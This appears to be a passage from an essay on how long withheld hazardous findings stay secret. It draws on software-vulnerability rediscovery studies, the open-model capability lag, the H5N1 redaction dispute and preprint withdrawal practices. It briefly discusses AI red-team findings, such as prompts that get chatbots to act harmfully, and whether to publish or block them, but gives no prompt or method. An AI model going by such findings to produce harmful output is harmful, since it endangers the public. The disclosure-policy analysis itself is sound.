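Rediscovery is hard to measure because people who find something and keep quiet don't appear in any record. Computer security has the best data, since researchers report software flaws individually, with dates. In 2017 two groups published estimates of rediscovery rates that differ by a factor of about three.

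*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied more than 200 software flaws that a private group had found and kept secret so it could exploit them. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 flaws in software that included Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

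Much of the difference comes from which flaws each group had data on. The Harvard authors studied flaws already reported to the software's maker, and they counted a rediscovery when a second person reported the same one. Reported flaws are probably easier to find than average, and researchers who hunt for cash rewards often point similar tools at the same new release. The flaws in RAND's data came from a skilled team that had good reason to look for ones that others would miss.

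The two groups also counted different events. In the RAND data, a rediscovery was recorded only if somebody made the flaw public, so an intelligence agency that found the same flaw and stayed silent would not appear. The rate also depends on how it is calculated. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, that would mean outsiders find about 13% of flaws a year, which is much closer to the Harvard figure.

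Either estimate could be the better guide to an AI finding, depending on how the team reached it. If the team got a widely used chatbot to do something harmful with a fairly obvious instruction, the finding is like a flaw in a popular browser, because thousands of other people have the same chatbot and some of them will try the same thing. A finding that required unusual laboratory data and two years of work is closer to the RAND stockpile. The toxin-design exercise is closer to the browser flaw, because it differed little from the company's routine work.

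### When the routes can't be separated

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published o1's test results and disclosed that training had involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It withheld the weights, most of the method and the model's full reasoning. Ten weeks later, in November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1. The full release followed on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1's preview, with downloadable weights and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained the model. Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

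This looks at least partly like reconstruction. OpenAI's announcement showed that the approach worked, which helps a rival decide where to use its computing power. But DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement-learning work months before the preview, and might have developed the approach anyway. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each of these contributed.

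The four months may also understate how far R1 lagged behind o1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, R1 matched o1 more closely on tests than in practice.

Epoch AI has estimated the same kind of interval for open models in general. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best model with downloadable weights and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The open models lagged by four months on average, or by six months if they had to score higher than the leading model. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

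The real gap may be wider. Epoch AI's researchers note that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cyber capabilities matter more for many dangerous findings, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in those at six to seven months.

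This lag measures much more than disclosure. A developer can catch up by reading its rivals' papers, but also by hiring their staff, distilling their models, buying more chips or having better ideas. When it catches up, the leading model's weights may still be secret. The lag also ends only when a developer publishes weights, so a company or government that keeps its model private could have caught up earlier without shortening the measured lag.

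The lag is still a useful guide for findings that depend mainly on how capable the model is, but a poor one for findings that depend on special training data or an unusual method. If a simple instruction brings out a dangerous ability in the best closed model, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability within roughly four to seven months, even if nobody leaks anything.

### A simple model of secrecy

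A small amount of arithmetic shows how the routes combine. Suppose there are N holders and each leaks at a rate of p per year. Let r be the yearly rate at which outsiders reconstruct the details, and d the yearly rate of independent rediscovery. If all these rates are constant and independent, they add up:

total rate = N × p + r + d

A rate is not quite a probability. A rate of 0.01 a year means about a 1% chance of the event in a year, but a rate of 2 a year means that the event takes six months on average. In any very short period, the chance that the secret ends is the total rate multiplied by the length of the period. Secrecy then decays in the same way as a radioactive atom, and the chance that the details are still secret after t years is

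exp(−total rate × t)

The expected length of secrecy is 1 / total rate, in years.

These numbers are invented. Let p be 0.01, r be 0.5 and d be 0.1, and suppose there are twelve holders, who could be a research team together with its editor and reviewers. The total rate is 0.12 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.72, so the expected secrecy is 1 / 0.72 = 1.39 years, or about 17 months. If the team had also shown the withheld details to the sixty workshop guests from the opening case, there would be 72 holders and the total rate would be 1.32. The details would then stay secret for about 9 months on average. The table adds a version in which reconstruction is four times as fast.

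| Holders | Reconstruction rate (r) | Total rate | Expected secrecy | Still secret after a year | Leak comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 16.7 months | 49% | 17% |
| 72 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 9.1 months | 27% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 2.22 | 5.4 months | 11% | 5% |
| 72 | 2 | 2.82 | 4.3 months | 6% | 26% |

The sixty extra holders shorten the team's period of secrecy by more than seven months if outsiders are slow to reconstruct the details, but by about five weeks if they are fast. In the fast case, outsiders would probably work out the details before any of the sixty talked.

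For the same reason, preventing every leak has a limited effect. Even if p were zero, the details would stay secret for only 1 / (r + d) years on average, which is 20 months with slow reconstruction and less than 6 months with fast. Leaks become the most likely way for the secret to end only when the number of holders exceeds (r + d) / p, which is 60 people in the slow case and 210 in the fast one. A team with a dozen holders and a revealing preprint should therefore worry more about what it publishes next than about leaks from its reviewers.

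The cases above give rough values for some of these rates. GPT-2's six months would correspond to an r of about 2. The RAND and Harvard percentages convert to values of d between about 0.06 and 0.22. With 12 holders and slow reconstruction, raising d from the lowest of these values to the highest shortens the expected secrecy from nearly 18 months to about 14. With fast reconstruction, the same increase shortens it by less than two weeks, so knowing r would often matter more than settling the disagreement between RAND and Harvard.

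There is no good estimate of p. For illustration, suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people for LLaMA (another invented number) and a leak typically took a week. Together, the holders would then leak at a rate of 52 times a year, or about 0.05 times a year each. On average, each person would have kept the secret for 19 years.

### What the assumptions leave out

A constant rate of disclosure describes some secrets fairly well. Given the RAND flaws' average life of 6.9 years, the formula implies that a quarter would become public within 2 years and a quarter would stay secret for more than 9.6. Ablon and Bogart estimated about 1.5 and 9.5 years.

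For AI, a constant r is much less realistic. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a reconstruction that costs $50,000 today would cost between about $800 and $17,000 in a year. If r starts at 0.5 and doubles every year, with 12 holders and the other rates as before, the chance that the details stay secret for two years is 7%, compared with 24% if r stays constant.

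The rate r can also jump if a new paper, a talk or a more capable agent supplies the step that outsiders were missing, as the announcement did in Kaminsky's case. Estimates of r from before a disclosure are therefore of little use for predicting r afterwards.

Leaks and reconstruction can also make each other more likely. A partial leak makes reconstruction easier, and holders may feel less bound by a secret that seems to be coming out anyway. Dullien's guess, for example, apparently led to Matasano's post. Holders also don't leak independently or at the same rate. If ten colleagues keep the details on one server, a single break-in exposes all their copies, so an eleventh colleague on that server adds less risk than a reviewer who keeps the files on a personal laptop.

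The formula also treats every way that secrecy can end as equally bad. The LLaMA leak made working weights available to anyone, while Leahy's unreleased copy of GPT-2 gave only one student access to a weaker model. A team that fears a single capable government should care about the first private reconstruction, which the team may never hear about. A team that fears widespread misuse by people with little skill should care about when someone publishes a version that is easy to use, which may take much longer. Parts of a finding can also stay secret for different lengths of time. GPT-2's design was public from the start, and Gokaslan and Cohen could replace its training data within months, but OpenAI's own weights stayed secret until OpenAI released them.

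Finally, the known cases are a biased sample. They exclude secrets that nobody has leaked, reconstructed or rediscovered, which makes secrets seem to last less time than they do. They also exclude private reconstructions and unnoticed thefts, which has the opposite effect. There is no obvious way to tell which error is larger.

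## The argument that restriction comes too late

If withheld details are likely to get out within a year or two, and part of the finding is already public, restricting the rest can look pointless. People who want a disputed paper published in full often make this argument, which has five steps:

1. The finding has already reached people whom nobody can bind to secrecy.
2. Anyone able to misuse it can now obtain the withheld details or rebuild them.
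3. Withholding those details therefore prevents no misuse.
4. Withholding them also harms science and the people who build defences.
5. The authors should therefore publish in full.

The argument works only if withholding the finding would prevent no misuse at all. In that case, even slight harm to science is enough to justify publication, and nobody has to estimate how dangerous the finding is, which makes the argument attractive. If withholding would stop or slow even a few people, editors still have to weigh that benefit against the harm to science.

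### The H5N1 bird-flu papers

A dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu tested the argument most thoroughly. The virus rarely infects people or passes between them, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other.

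Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. According to *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, an eyewitness account in Scientific American, hundreds of flu specialists heard the talk, and Fouchier declined to say exactly where the mutations were. Their locations and the full methods were in the manuscripts that the two teams sent to *Science* and *Nature*.

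In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) describes what happened next. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the United States government. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the health department then asked the board for advice. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that members spent five and a half weeks on the papers. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had not recommended such a restriction before.

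The members explained their position in a joint article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the details could help a person, organisation or government to develop similar viruses. They wanted the basic result published so that countries could prepare in case such a virus emerged naturally.

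The board could only advise. The journals agreed in principle to redact the papers, but only if the government set up a way to handle the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The government said it was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need, but had nothing ready by February 2012, when the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

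At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The government accepted this advice in April and announced its decision in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to Science News' *Designer Flu*.

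### Why the board changed its mind

Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, thought the research should never have received funding. In Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he explained the board's reversal by saying that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. He said that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified."

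The board's majority gave different reasons. They thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

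The majority made six findings, and none was that the details had already got out. The board also said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would enable someone to make a virus with both properties. That advice would have made little sense if the members had thought it was too late to withhold anything.

The six dissenters also argued that Fouchier's revised manuscript would immediately enable misuse, since his altered viruses seemed as pathogenic as the original strain.

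A practical problem probably mattered too. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction couldn't work because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. This is a good reason to publish, but it differs from Ebright's, because if an agency had set up a way to send the details, the journals could have redacted the same papers despite the talk in Malta.

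### What the early audience knew

The people in Malta had not promised secrecy, as far as is known, so the argument is right that nobody could bind them. But they had heard only part of the finding. In the press report *Too late to contain killer flu science, say experts*, some scientists said that flu researchers had already shared the information widely. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reported that only a select group outside the two teams had read the drafts. Both reports can be right if researchers shared the result and a rough idea of the method.

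Early audiences are also unlikely to contain many people who would misuse a finding. The audience in Malta was mostly flu researchers and health officials. The best objection is that an expert may also misuse a finding. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. A state with a weapons programme could also send someone to an ordinary conference. Researchers should therefore assume that a hostile listener knows whatever the speaker said, but that is no reason to give the listener details that the speaker withheld.

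The audience in Malta had also heard an exaggerated version of the result. The conference newspaper quoted Fouchier as saying the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. At a public meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012, he said it did not, and that ferrets infected through the air did not become severely ill. Cohen asked him about the discrepancy and got no reply. In the meantime, ABC News had reported that the virus killed all 40 animals exposed to it through the air.

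After a partial disclosure, correcting such errors is a better reason to say more than the argument that restriction comes too late. But the correction can be limited in what it reveals. Almost four months before *Science* published his paper, Fouchier described how the animals had fared.

### Who could fill in the gaps

Participants at the WHO meeting argued that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had removed, because neither team had used novel methods. Peter Doherty and Paul Thomas also argued that full publication would add little to an already tiny risk of misuse (BioMed Central, *Transmissible H5N1 if they publish will we perish*, 2012). But Fouchier had told the news agency AFP that repeating the work required highly skilled people, a very large team and specialised facilities (*Killer flu virus threat over-hyped*, 2011).

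The WHO participants made the work sound easy and Fouchier made it sound hard, but both can be right. If only experts can do the work, and all of them can supply the missing steps, redaction stops nobody. It helps only against people who could follow complete instructions but could not fill in the gaps themselves. So whether it was too late to redact the flu papers depended largely on how many such people there were.

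The board may never have got a good answer to this question. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that the March meeting included no unbiased review of whether people without great expertise or resources could now repeat the experiments. He thought the experts who addressed the question had a conflict of interest because they did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka (CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, 2012). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research and organised the meeting, denied slanting it (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

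Redaction probably makes the least difference to the most and least capable misusers. A state with good virologists might lose some months, but it would know from the announcement alone that the experiment could work. A person with no training or laboratory would almost certainly fail even with the full paper. Redaction would do more to slow a small group with a laboratory and some training, which, without the full paper, might spend a long time on approaches that don't work.

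With many AI findings, redaction can also stop an unskilled individual, who may be able to copy a prompt but not write one. A skilled team might soon find a prompt that works equally well. Restricting a finding can therefore still be worthwhile when it is too late to keep it from skilled teams, because it can keep the finding from everyone else.

At the National Academies workshop, Diane DiEuliis gave another reason to keep small obstacles in place. She said that biosecurity policy has generally relied on many small hurdles, which can lead someone considering misuse to decide it isn't worth the trouble. This approach works best against people with only a passing interest, because determined people will keep going.

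### What withholding costs

Withholding the H5N1 findings could plausibly have harmed science and defence, but the board disagreed about how much. The majority hoped that laboratories would look for the mutations in viruses from birds and people, and that governments would use the results when choosing which vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters doubted that viruses in nature would evolve the same way as those in the laboratory. They also pointed out that existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Osterholm said experts at the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization had told him that the data would not fundamentally change practice in the affected countries without major new resources.

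Restriction also raised a question of fairness. In *The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and others, 2012), a set of expert views published in *Nature*, Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus noted that most human deaths from H5N1 had occurred in Asia and the Middle East, while one country's advisory board was dominating the discussion of what scientists in those regions could read.

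Secrecy made the debate worse. Ehrlich recalled that people who had not read the manuscripts commented on them, and that some leaks misrepresented the board's discussions. Members could not correct these errors without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

These harms are real, but most of them depend on how the journals withhold the details. Withholding the mutations hampers surveillance much less if the right laboratories can still get them in confidence. The too-late argument rests on the assumption that full publication and complete secrecy are the only choices.

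### What a delay is worth

At the National Academies workshop, Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv made a more moderate case against restriction. He accepted that restrictions are sometimes necessary but thought they were usually futile, because science and technology are advancing so fast that restrictions tend only to delay the spread or use of information.

A delay can still prevent harm if people use it to prepare. In *The fight over flu*, Kwok-Yung Yuen, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Hong Kong, supported redaction for this reason. He accepted that it would not stop rogue individuals or nations from developing a dangerous virus, but he thought it would "buy some time" to find and stockpile drugs and vaccines.

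Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose that publishing the details would create a 1% chance of a serious attack each year until a defence is ready, which will take three years. Publishing now then carries a total risk of about 3%. If the details stay secret for the first 17 months, the average in the slow case of the secrecy model with 12 holders, attackers have only 19 months to use them, and the risk falls to about 1.6%. But if nobody is working on a defence, the same yearly risk starts 17 months later and continues indefinitely.

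Sigurðsson's view is even stronger when defenders need the withheld details. Suppose that without them the defence takes four and a half years instead of three. Attackers then have 37 months instead of 36, so the restriction slightly increases the risk. In this simple model, restriction helps only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

To address this problem, Yuen proposed that directors of public-health laboratories in the WHO's surveillance network receive details of the mutations after signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants at the WHO meeting doubted that anyone could set up such a system quickly, or keep the details confidential once people in many countries had them.

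The delay was modest. Kawaoka's paper appeared a little over five months after the board first recommended redaction, and Fouchier's after seven. In that time, the United States adopted a policy requiring its research agencies to check proposals involving certain dangerous pathogens for dual-use risks. Flu researchers also paused experiments of this kind, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. But the board's March findings don't mention any drug or vaccine developed or stockpiled in the meantime. The delay gave officials time to write rules, but it probably did little of what Yuen had hoped for.

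### Escaping review by speaking first

If journals accepted early disclosure as a reason to publish in full, some later authors would have a reason to give detailed talks before submitting their papers, because they could then avoid review. Nothing suggests that Fouchier intended this, since he withheld the exact mutations when he spoke in Malta.

Someone who favours publication can fairly reply that this is a complaint about the authors' conduct, and that it would be better for a funder or employer to penalise them. If the details really are public, a journal that refuses to print them mainly inconveniences honest readers, and the authors have already had their publicity. This reply is convincing for details that are already public, but it doesn't justify publishing details the authors have not disclosed.

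Authors can also get a dangerous result past reviewers in small steps. According to Osterholm's letter, Fouchier told the board in March that he already had a further result not in his manuscript. Osterholm asked how the issues would differ when the next, "incrementally changed" manuscript arrived. Each paper in a series may add little to what is public, so the authors can say every time that the important part is already out. Together, the papers may disclose something that no board would have approved as a single paper.

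Earlier review would make both problems less likely. The board said researchers and funders should identify dual-use issues early in the research, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. Ebright called the new requirement to review proposals in advance "critically important", but thought the lack of an independent check on the agencies' reviews was a serious weakness.

### Horsepox and the milk supply

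The claim that researchers had synthesized horsepox virus was public for about ten months before the full method was. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had made the virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA as a possible vaccine. Evans described the work to a WHO committee on smallpox research in November 2016. Tonix, the company working with him, announced it in March 2017, and a news story in *Science* that July set off a wider dispute. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after two other journals had turned it down.

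Before the wider dispute, smallpox specialists and anyone who read the company's announcement could have known that the team had made the virus. But there is no sign that the full method had spread beyond the team and the editors and reviewers who considered the paper.

Experts in synthetic biology were not surprised that someone could make a virus of that size. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, conceded this but still called the publicity hazardous, because most people would not have connected earlier work on other organisms with dangerous viruses until the news coverage explained the connection. A less expert misuser may therefore learn from publicity what experts already know.

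Esvelt also identified safer options that outside experts could have suggested if they had known about the project in advance. The team might have published the vaccine results without mentioning the origin of the virus, or made a virus of similar size that had no especially deadly relative. By the time *PLOS ONE* considered the paper, it was too late for either. A journal could still have cut the methods section, though Esvelt's account suggests that this would barely have hindered experts.

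The full text of a 2005 paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu had reached more outsiders before the government objected. The two Stanford researchers had modelled what would happen if someone put botulinum toxin into the milk supply, and which precautions would help. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted the paper and given journalists advance copies under embargo. In late May, days before the planned release, a senior US health department official asked the journal not to publish, arguing that the paper would guide terrorists. The journal held it back while the academy's leaders met officials, then published it in full on 28 June, about a month late. Wein had already described the work in *The New York Times* on 30 May.

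The editors, reviewers and journalists therefore had the whole paper before the official intervened, and newspaper readers soon had an outline. But Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended publication on other grounds. He argued that a terrorist could easily find the critical facts online, and that the analysis would help the government and the dairy industry protect the milk supply.

The point that the facts were online leaves out the work of combining them into a model, which Wein and Liu had done and a terrorist would still have had to do. Alberts's point about defence was stronger, because the dairy industry had to adopt many of the precautions and officials can't easily brief a whole industry in secret.

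### If someone else will publish anyway

Authors sometimes defend publication by predicting that another team will soon release the same finding. Gigi Gronvall made a related point about research in general at the National Academies workshop, saying that if the United States stopped malicious actors, they could still do the work elsewhere.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem with such decisions that they call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each act alone, the group most optimistic about acting determines the outcome, even if all the others correctly judge that acting would be a mistake.

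Suppose ten teams independently have a finding that would do more harm than good if anyone published it, and each team has a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

Although this seems to support the author who expects someone else to publish, holding back still preserves a 39% chance that the finding stays secret, because the chance that at least one of the other nine teams publishes is 61%. The expectation can also be self-fulfilling. If it makes teams more willing to publish, and each team's probability of publishing rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes rises to 97%.

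The 65% figure assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. Teams that attend the same workshops and read the same papers may make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. If all ten always made the same choice, it would be only 10%.

Teams can reduce the risk much further by deciding together. If publication required at least six of the ten votes, and the mistakes were still independent, the teams would wrongly publish only about once in 7,000 cases. They could also wrongly suppress something useful, especially if every team had a veto, because a single overcautious team could then block publication.

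Once part of a finding is public, the unilateralist's curse no longer matters much for that part. Repeating the public part may still make it easier to find, which is why Esvelt deliberately left out citations when he mentioned hazardous information that was already online. But the curse still applies to the withheld details, because any team that has them can release them on its own. If five teams have the method, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If the published claim prompts 15 more teams to work out the method, the chance rises to 88%.

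The WHO meeting on the H5N1 dispute noted that the two teams had found different sets of mutations. Either team could have published its own without revealing all of the other's. Both agreed to wait, and 37 colleagues joined them in pausing similar experiments. The pause applied to experiments rather than publication, but while it lasted, another team was less likely to soon have a similar virus to write about.

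## Taking down what is already public

Authors sometimes recognise a hazard only after putting a paper online, and many then try to take it down. Whether they succeed depends on the server and how fast they act.

arXiv announces new papers in daily batches, and until the announcement an author can simply delete a submission. arXiv's help page *To replace an article* puts the daily cut-off at 14:00 US Eastern Time and counts Friday afternoon to Monday afternoon as one day. An author therefore has between a few hours and a long weekend to reconsider.

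After arXiv announces a paper, its authors can only withdraw or replace it. Under arXiv's rules (*Withdrawing an article*), a withdrawal creates a new version without the full text, which readers see first. The authors must give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. Anyone can still download the earlier version from the same page. arXiv keeps old versions because it considers them a permanent part of the scientific record, which helps settle who had a result first (*Submission Version Availability*).

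Replacing the paper with a redacted version may be worse. The original stays public, and arXiv's daily emails list replacements up to the fifth version. Free tools can automatically compare two versions of an arXiv paper, so readers can quickly find the deleted passages, just as attackers can find a vulnerability by comparing software before and after a fix.

bioRxiv also keeps the original manuscript of a withdrawn preprint, under a tab called Info/History. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the server stamps "Withdrawn" on every earlier PDF, adds the word to the title, and passes the change on to search engines and indexes. But unlike arXiv's public rules on withdrawal, bioRxiv's policy has an exception for hazards. In very rare cases, it removes a preprint because the information endangers the public or an individual.

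Preprint servers designed withdrawal mainly to warn readers about mistakes, so they make it conspicuous and keep the original for comparison. Researchers withdrawing a hazardous paper need its text removed and little attention drawn to it. Some servers come closer to this. The Open Science Framework, which hosts preprints in many fields, removes the text and leaves only basic information such as the title and authors (*Withdrawing a Preprint*). SSRN, used mostly by social scientists, removes both the PDF and the abstract when it withdraws a preprint whose journal article has been retracted (*SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*).

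### Where copies persist

Even if a server removes a paper completely, other people may have copies. For *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) collected the source files of 2.7 million arXiv papers. They took those up to October 2020 from the Internet Archive and most of the rest from bulk copies that arXiv offers through Amazon's cloud storage. They found that authors can ask arXiv to take down source files, an option arXiv doesn't document, but that these requests can't remove copies from mirrors. The bulk collections hold only one version of each paper, so they may lack a version that the authors quickly replaced.

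Authors who cut a method from a paper before posting it also risk publishing the deleted paragraphs in its source files. Most arXiv authors write in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and arXiv publishes their LaTeX files alongside the PDF. In 88% of the papers with such files, Pennekamp and colleagues found material that the PDF did not need, such as old comments or unused files. The source files of a paper on OpenAI's model GPT-4 contained comments about toxicity that the authors had left out of the text.

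Pennekamp and colleagues warned 2,660 authors about leaks such as passwords and open links to private documents. Seven replied that they had since uploaded a clean version, not realising that the old one was still available. Changing the password or closing the linked document works better because it makes the leaked text useless. Researchers who have posted a dangerous prompt for a company's hosted model can similarly ask the company to block it.

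Published code is also hard to withdraw. When an owner deletes a public repository on GitHub, its forks (other users' copies on the site) stay online. In October 2020 the American recording industry's trade body had GitHub take down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. Users soon posted new copies, and GitHub restored the original the next month.

Datasets can also stay in use after their creators take them down. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three controversial datasets of images of people. The creators of two of the datasets took them down in 2019, but researchers kept using them, partly through derived datasets that were still online.

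AI developers have copies too. The Pile, an open training set that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes a large collection of arXiv papers. Withdrawing a paper does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### When removal draws attention

Drawing on the server's experience, Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told the National Academies workshop that people and machines copy and archive information as soon as it appears online. arXiv sometimes corrects or removes material, he said, but "the content is forever." He added that removing or altering a paper can draw attention to it and make people ask why. He concluded that it may sometimes be safer to leave hazardous content where it is.

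Copies of a paper will probably survive its removal, but most readers won't go looking for them. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around China's internet censorship, and about half never activated them. Removing a paper from its usual page can therefore keep it from casual readers, though a determined reader will find a copy.

The second lesson is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website about the Californian coast. The photograph had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site in the following month.

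Two studies of book bans in the United States give a better idea of how often removal backfires than one famous lawsuit can. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared library loans of the most frequently banned books with loans of similar titles and found that bans raised circulation by about 12%. Marcelo Goncalves and colleagues studied 2,532 school bans from the 2021–22 school year and found that interest in the books hardly changed. The results most likely differ because the first study covered famous disputes and the second covered mostly little-known children's books.

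Abruptly removing something people use regularly also attracts attention. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's sudden block on Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014. Many users installed tools to get around the block, and then also used them to reach sites the government had blocked for years. An obscure preprint has no regular users, so its removal could easily go unnoticed.

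Even a removal that nobody notices at first may leave traces. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask Google to stop listing certain pages in searches for their names. Minhui Xue and colleagues showed that an outsider could identify delisted newspaper articles by searching for the people named in them and checking which articles failed to appear. Outsiders don't need to do this when a preprint server posts a withdrawal notice. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) compiled more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, with the authors' stated reasons, into a dataset called WithdrarXiv. They built it to study retractions, but anyone looking for hazards could search a similar list.

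A small test by Pennekamp and colleagues supports leaving public material up. In May 2025 they posted an arXiv paper with several web addresses hidden in its source files and recorded who visited them. By the time they published their study, visitors had used only the addresses that also appeared in the PDF. The test involved one harmless paper, and it would have missed anyone who read the files without following the links.

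Removing an obscure paper can increase its expected readership even when the risk of publicity is small. Suppose a paper has 20 readers a month and removal would cut this to 5, preventing 180 readings over a year. If a controversy over the removal would bring 5,000 new readers, removal increases the expected number of readers once the chance of a controversy exceeds 3.6%. If the paper instead had 2,000 readers a month and removal would cut this to 500, even a controversy that was certain to happen would have to bring 18,000 new readers to cancel the benefit.

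This calculation treats all readers alike, although a few malicious ones matter more than thousands of curious ones. None of the studies above measured malicious readers. Automated searches may also make obscurity less protective. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints for dual-use research of concern. A malicious reader could run a similar search and would find an obscure paper as easily as a famous one.

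Sigurðsson's advice therefore makes most sense for an obscure paper on a server that would mark it as withdrawn but keep the text online. If the server can remove the text without a public explanation, early removal is usually better. Withdrawing an already notorious paper attracts little extra attention, but it also achieves little unless the server removes the text.

### The fission silence

Silence can also attract attention when a whole field stops publishing. In January 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms could split, which physicists soon called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that fission might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing certain measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published an important result in April. Within days,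 two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a powerful new explosive.

American physicists tried again in 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission. Authors could have their papers held until after the war and keep the original submission date, so they did not lose credit.

Withholding results kept some useful details from Germany. Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite, a fairly cheap material, would work in a reactor. German physicists tested an impure sample, got a discouraging result and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, since cost and the army's priorities also mattered.

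In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger, and an American journal printed a short notice of their work. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and saw that leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

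The Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume that September. Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive, because in 1941 Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb. But he had correctly inferred from journals alone that other countries took the idea seriously, so the silence had, in Bostrom's terms, revealed the idea even though it protected the data.

How much a silence reveals depends on how unusual it is. Suppose Flyorov had begun with a 10% suspicion of a secret programme. If such a programme would certainly empty the journals, and there was only a 5% chance that so active a field would go quiet for ordinary reasons, the silence should have raised his suspicion to about 69%:

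0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

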